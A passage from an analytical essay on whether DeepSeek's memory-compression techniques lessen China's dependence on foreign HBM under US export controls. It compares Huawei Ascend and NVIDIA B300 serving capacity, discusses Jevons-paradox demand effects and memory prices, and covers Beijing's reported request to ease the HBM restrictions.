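Patel and colleagues made the strongest version of this case in September 2025, arguing that China would have no domestic AI accelerator industry without foreign HBM. They predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it obtained more HBM. They considered LPDDR too slow for serving leading models at scale or for modern reinforcement learning.

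Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million chips is closer to this than it looks, because only half of those chips contain HBM, most of it from old stockpiles or smuggling. Patel and colleagues seem to have been right about the HBM supply but too dismissive of the alternatives. They did not expect Huawei to make 750,000 chips with slower memory and use them for prefill.

HBM also still seems scarce. In September 2026, five months after DeepSeek released V4, whose cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's, Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers increasingly relied on the grey market for HBM. The chip designer Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to 100,000 processors, and had given ByteDance some that it had meant to use itself.

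Compression may have helped despite these reports. Companies need time to replace older models, and the shortage might have been worse without the savings. But if software had removed the need for HBM, chipmakers would have little reason to pay several times the normal price for it.

### Do unrestricted labs gain as much?

DeepSeek publishes its methods, so its American competitors can use them too. CSIS reported that American firms were already adapting DeepSeek's techniques in early 2025.

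CSIS adds that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's methods but kept them secret. Publishing those methods would have helped the Americans little, while other Chinese labs could use them to catch up. Methods that were new to everyone would benefit both countries more evenly.

Companies outside China also have good reasons to save memory. NVIDIA is reducing the memory in its flagship chip for 2027 because of high costs and limited supply, according to Epoch AI. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026) compares two generations of NVIDIA's systems, Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin. HBM capacity per chip rose by only about 3%, while output per dollar on a test of AI agents rose by up to 30 times. The 30-times figure is NVIDIA's own best case, and much of the gain has nothing to do with saving memory. For example, bandwidth rose from 8 to 22 TB per second, according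 to Epoch AI.

The earlier example of DeepSeek-V3 at 128K tokens can show whether the side with less memory gains more. NVIDIA's B300 can serve 56 users with the original cache, 560 with a cache one-tenth the size, and about 1,735 with a cache one-fortieth the size. The table shows how many users one B300 can serve for each user on a Huawei chip.

| B300 compared with | Original cache | 10 times smaller | 40 times smaller |
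|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Ascend 950DT, 144 GB | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

With extreme compression, arithmetic speed limits every chip, and the B300's 8-bit arithmetic is 4.5 times as fast as either Ascend's. The 950PR, which has the least bandwidth, catches up slightly. Both versions of the 950DT fall further behind because compression removes the memory limits that had slowed the B300.

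This disadvantage is likely to grow. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than NVIDIA's in 2026. By 2028, it expects NVIDIA's chips to have 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte as Huawei's and nine times as much computing power. NVIDIA's chips could then serve far more of the extra users that memory-saving techniques fit into each gigabyte.

The side with less memory can still gain more from compression in some ways. Each gigabyte saved is worth more to a company that pays grey-market prices. Compression can also make a task practical on a chip that could barely run it before. At one million tokens, a 96 GB Ascend 950DT has room for only one V3 user, while a B300 has room for seven. With a tenfold smaller cache, the Ascend could hold 18 users and the B300 could hold 73. The Ascend gains proportionally more because it was previously wasting almost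 enough space for a second user.

### Where the saved memory goes

Efficiency reduces total demand only if people don't respond by using much more. In *更多Token、更多芯片！Kimi K3体现“杰文斯悖论”，效率提升反而增加资源消耗*, 赵 reported in July 2026 that the Citi analyst Peter Lee expected the low running costs of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to attract so much use that total demand for server DRAM and SSDs would rise. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Vivek Arya of Bank of America expected American labs to respond to strong Chinese models by buying more computing power.

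In the example at the start of this section, use would have to grow 2.2-fold to bring memory demand back to its old level, assuming that providers add more copies of the same system. Recent growth in the length of AI output makes that plausible. In *AI推理如何创造新的内存需求*, 卜 cites NVIDIA figures showing that the average output per question has grown more than fivefold a year since late 2024, to about 30,000–40,000 tokens. If the full text in each cache grew fivefold a year, that growth would cancel out a tenfold compression in about 17 months.

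Inputs are getting longer too. Requests in Moonshot's 2024 sample averaged 8,590 input tokens, while those in DeepSeek's December 2026 figures averaged 98,000. The shorter input would need about 0.6 GB of cache in V3, while the longer one needs 0.09 GB in V4.1-Flash. Compression therefore far more than offset the growth in input length, although the two companies' services may attract different kinds of users.

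Some of the saved memory also goes to larger models. V4.1-Flash has 268 billion more parameters in its main network than V4-Flash, and at 4 bits each they take up an extra 134 GB. Its smaller cache saves about 2,600 bytes per token, so it needs more HBM than V4-Flash unless each copy handles at least 51 million tokens of active text, or about 520 requests of 98,000 tokens. DeepSeek presents the savings as a way to support longer tasks and more users, and does not suggest it will need less hardware.

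Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, made a similar point about training. In a passage that CSIS quotes, he argued that companies use their efficiency gains to train smarter models, limited only by how much money they have.

In China, the limit is often the supply of chips. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek deliberately ran R1 slowly to save computing power, and that unmet demand would immediately absorb any new capacity. Under those conditions, providers would use the HBM they save to offer faster responses or serve people who would otherwise have to wait.

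The rush for Huawei's chips after DeepSeek-V4's release in April 2026 fits this pattern. Within days, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had all approached Huawei about new orders for the Ascend 950, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). DeepSeek expected to cut V4-Pro's price significantly later in the year, once Huawei could make more chips.

But the rush does not clearly show that saving memory increased demand. DeepSeek had adapted V4 to Ascend, which made the chips more useful, and Beijing had blocked imports of NVIDIA's H20, so some companies may just have needed a replacement. The rush also provides little evidence about HBM, because the 950PR, the only version in production at the time, probably contains none. Capacity blamed the limited supply on restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

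Memory prices show that demand stayed high worldwide. *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌* (葉, 2026) cites TrendForce forecasts that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026 and another 58–63% in the second, roughly tripling the price. By September, memory cost five to seven times as much as in early 2025, according to China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026).

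These figures show that compression had not yet created a glut, but they can't show how much memory AI companies would have bought without compression. Prices also rose because manufacturers moved production from ordinary memory to products for AI servers.

Investors briefly worried that V4.1-Flash would reduce demand for memory. Samsung's shares fell 3.5% and SK Hynix's fell 2.2% on September 11, after DeepSeek said its models needed less HBM, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts* (2026). Fears of higher US interest rates also weighed on technology shares that day. Ha SeokKeun, chief investment officer of Eugene Asset Management, thought new models from Meta and OpenAI would matter more in the long run because they would increase the use of AI.

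### China's request for relief from the HBM controls

Chinese officials have reportedly treated HBM as a problem that software alone would not solve. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that Beijing wanted the HBM restrictions eased as part of a trade deal. According to Reuters' summary of the story, *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal*, China was concerned that the controls made it harder for its companies to develop their own AI chips. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quotes one of the *Financial Times*' sources as saying that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". SMIC makes most of Huawei's logic dies in China.

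Patel and colleagues noted that the request left out lithography machines and better access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. That suggests HBM was the more urgent shortage. But the reports rely on unnamed sources, and governments often ask for more in negotiations than they expect to get.

The request also came before V4 and V4.1-Flash, so it can't show whether Beijing would still give HBM the same priority. But DeepSeek had already published multi-head latent attention by then, and the controls evidently still mattered.

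The United States has since kept the control on separate stacks. It tightened the rules on rented computing power in November 2026, and China condemned the move hours before President Trump was due in Shenzhen for a summit and an expected meeting with Xi, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).
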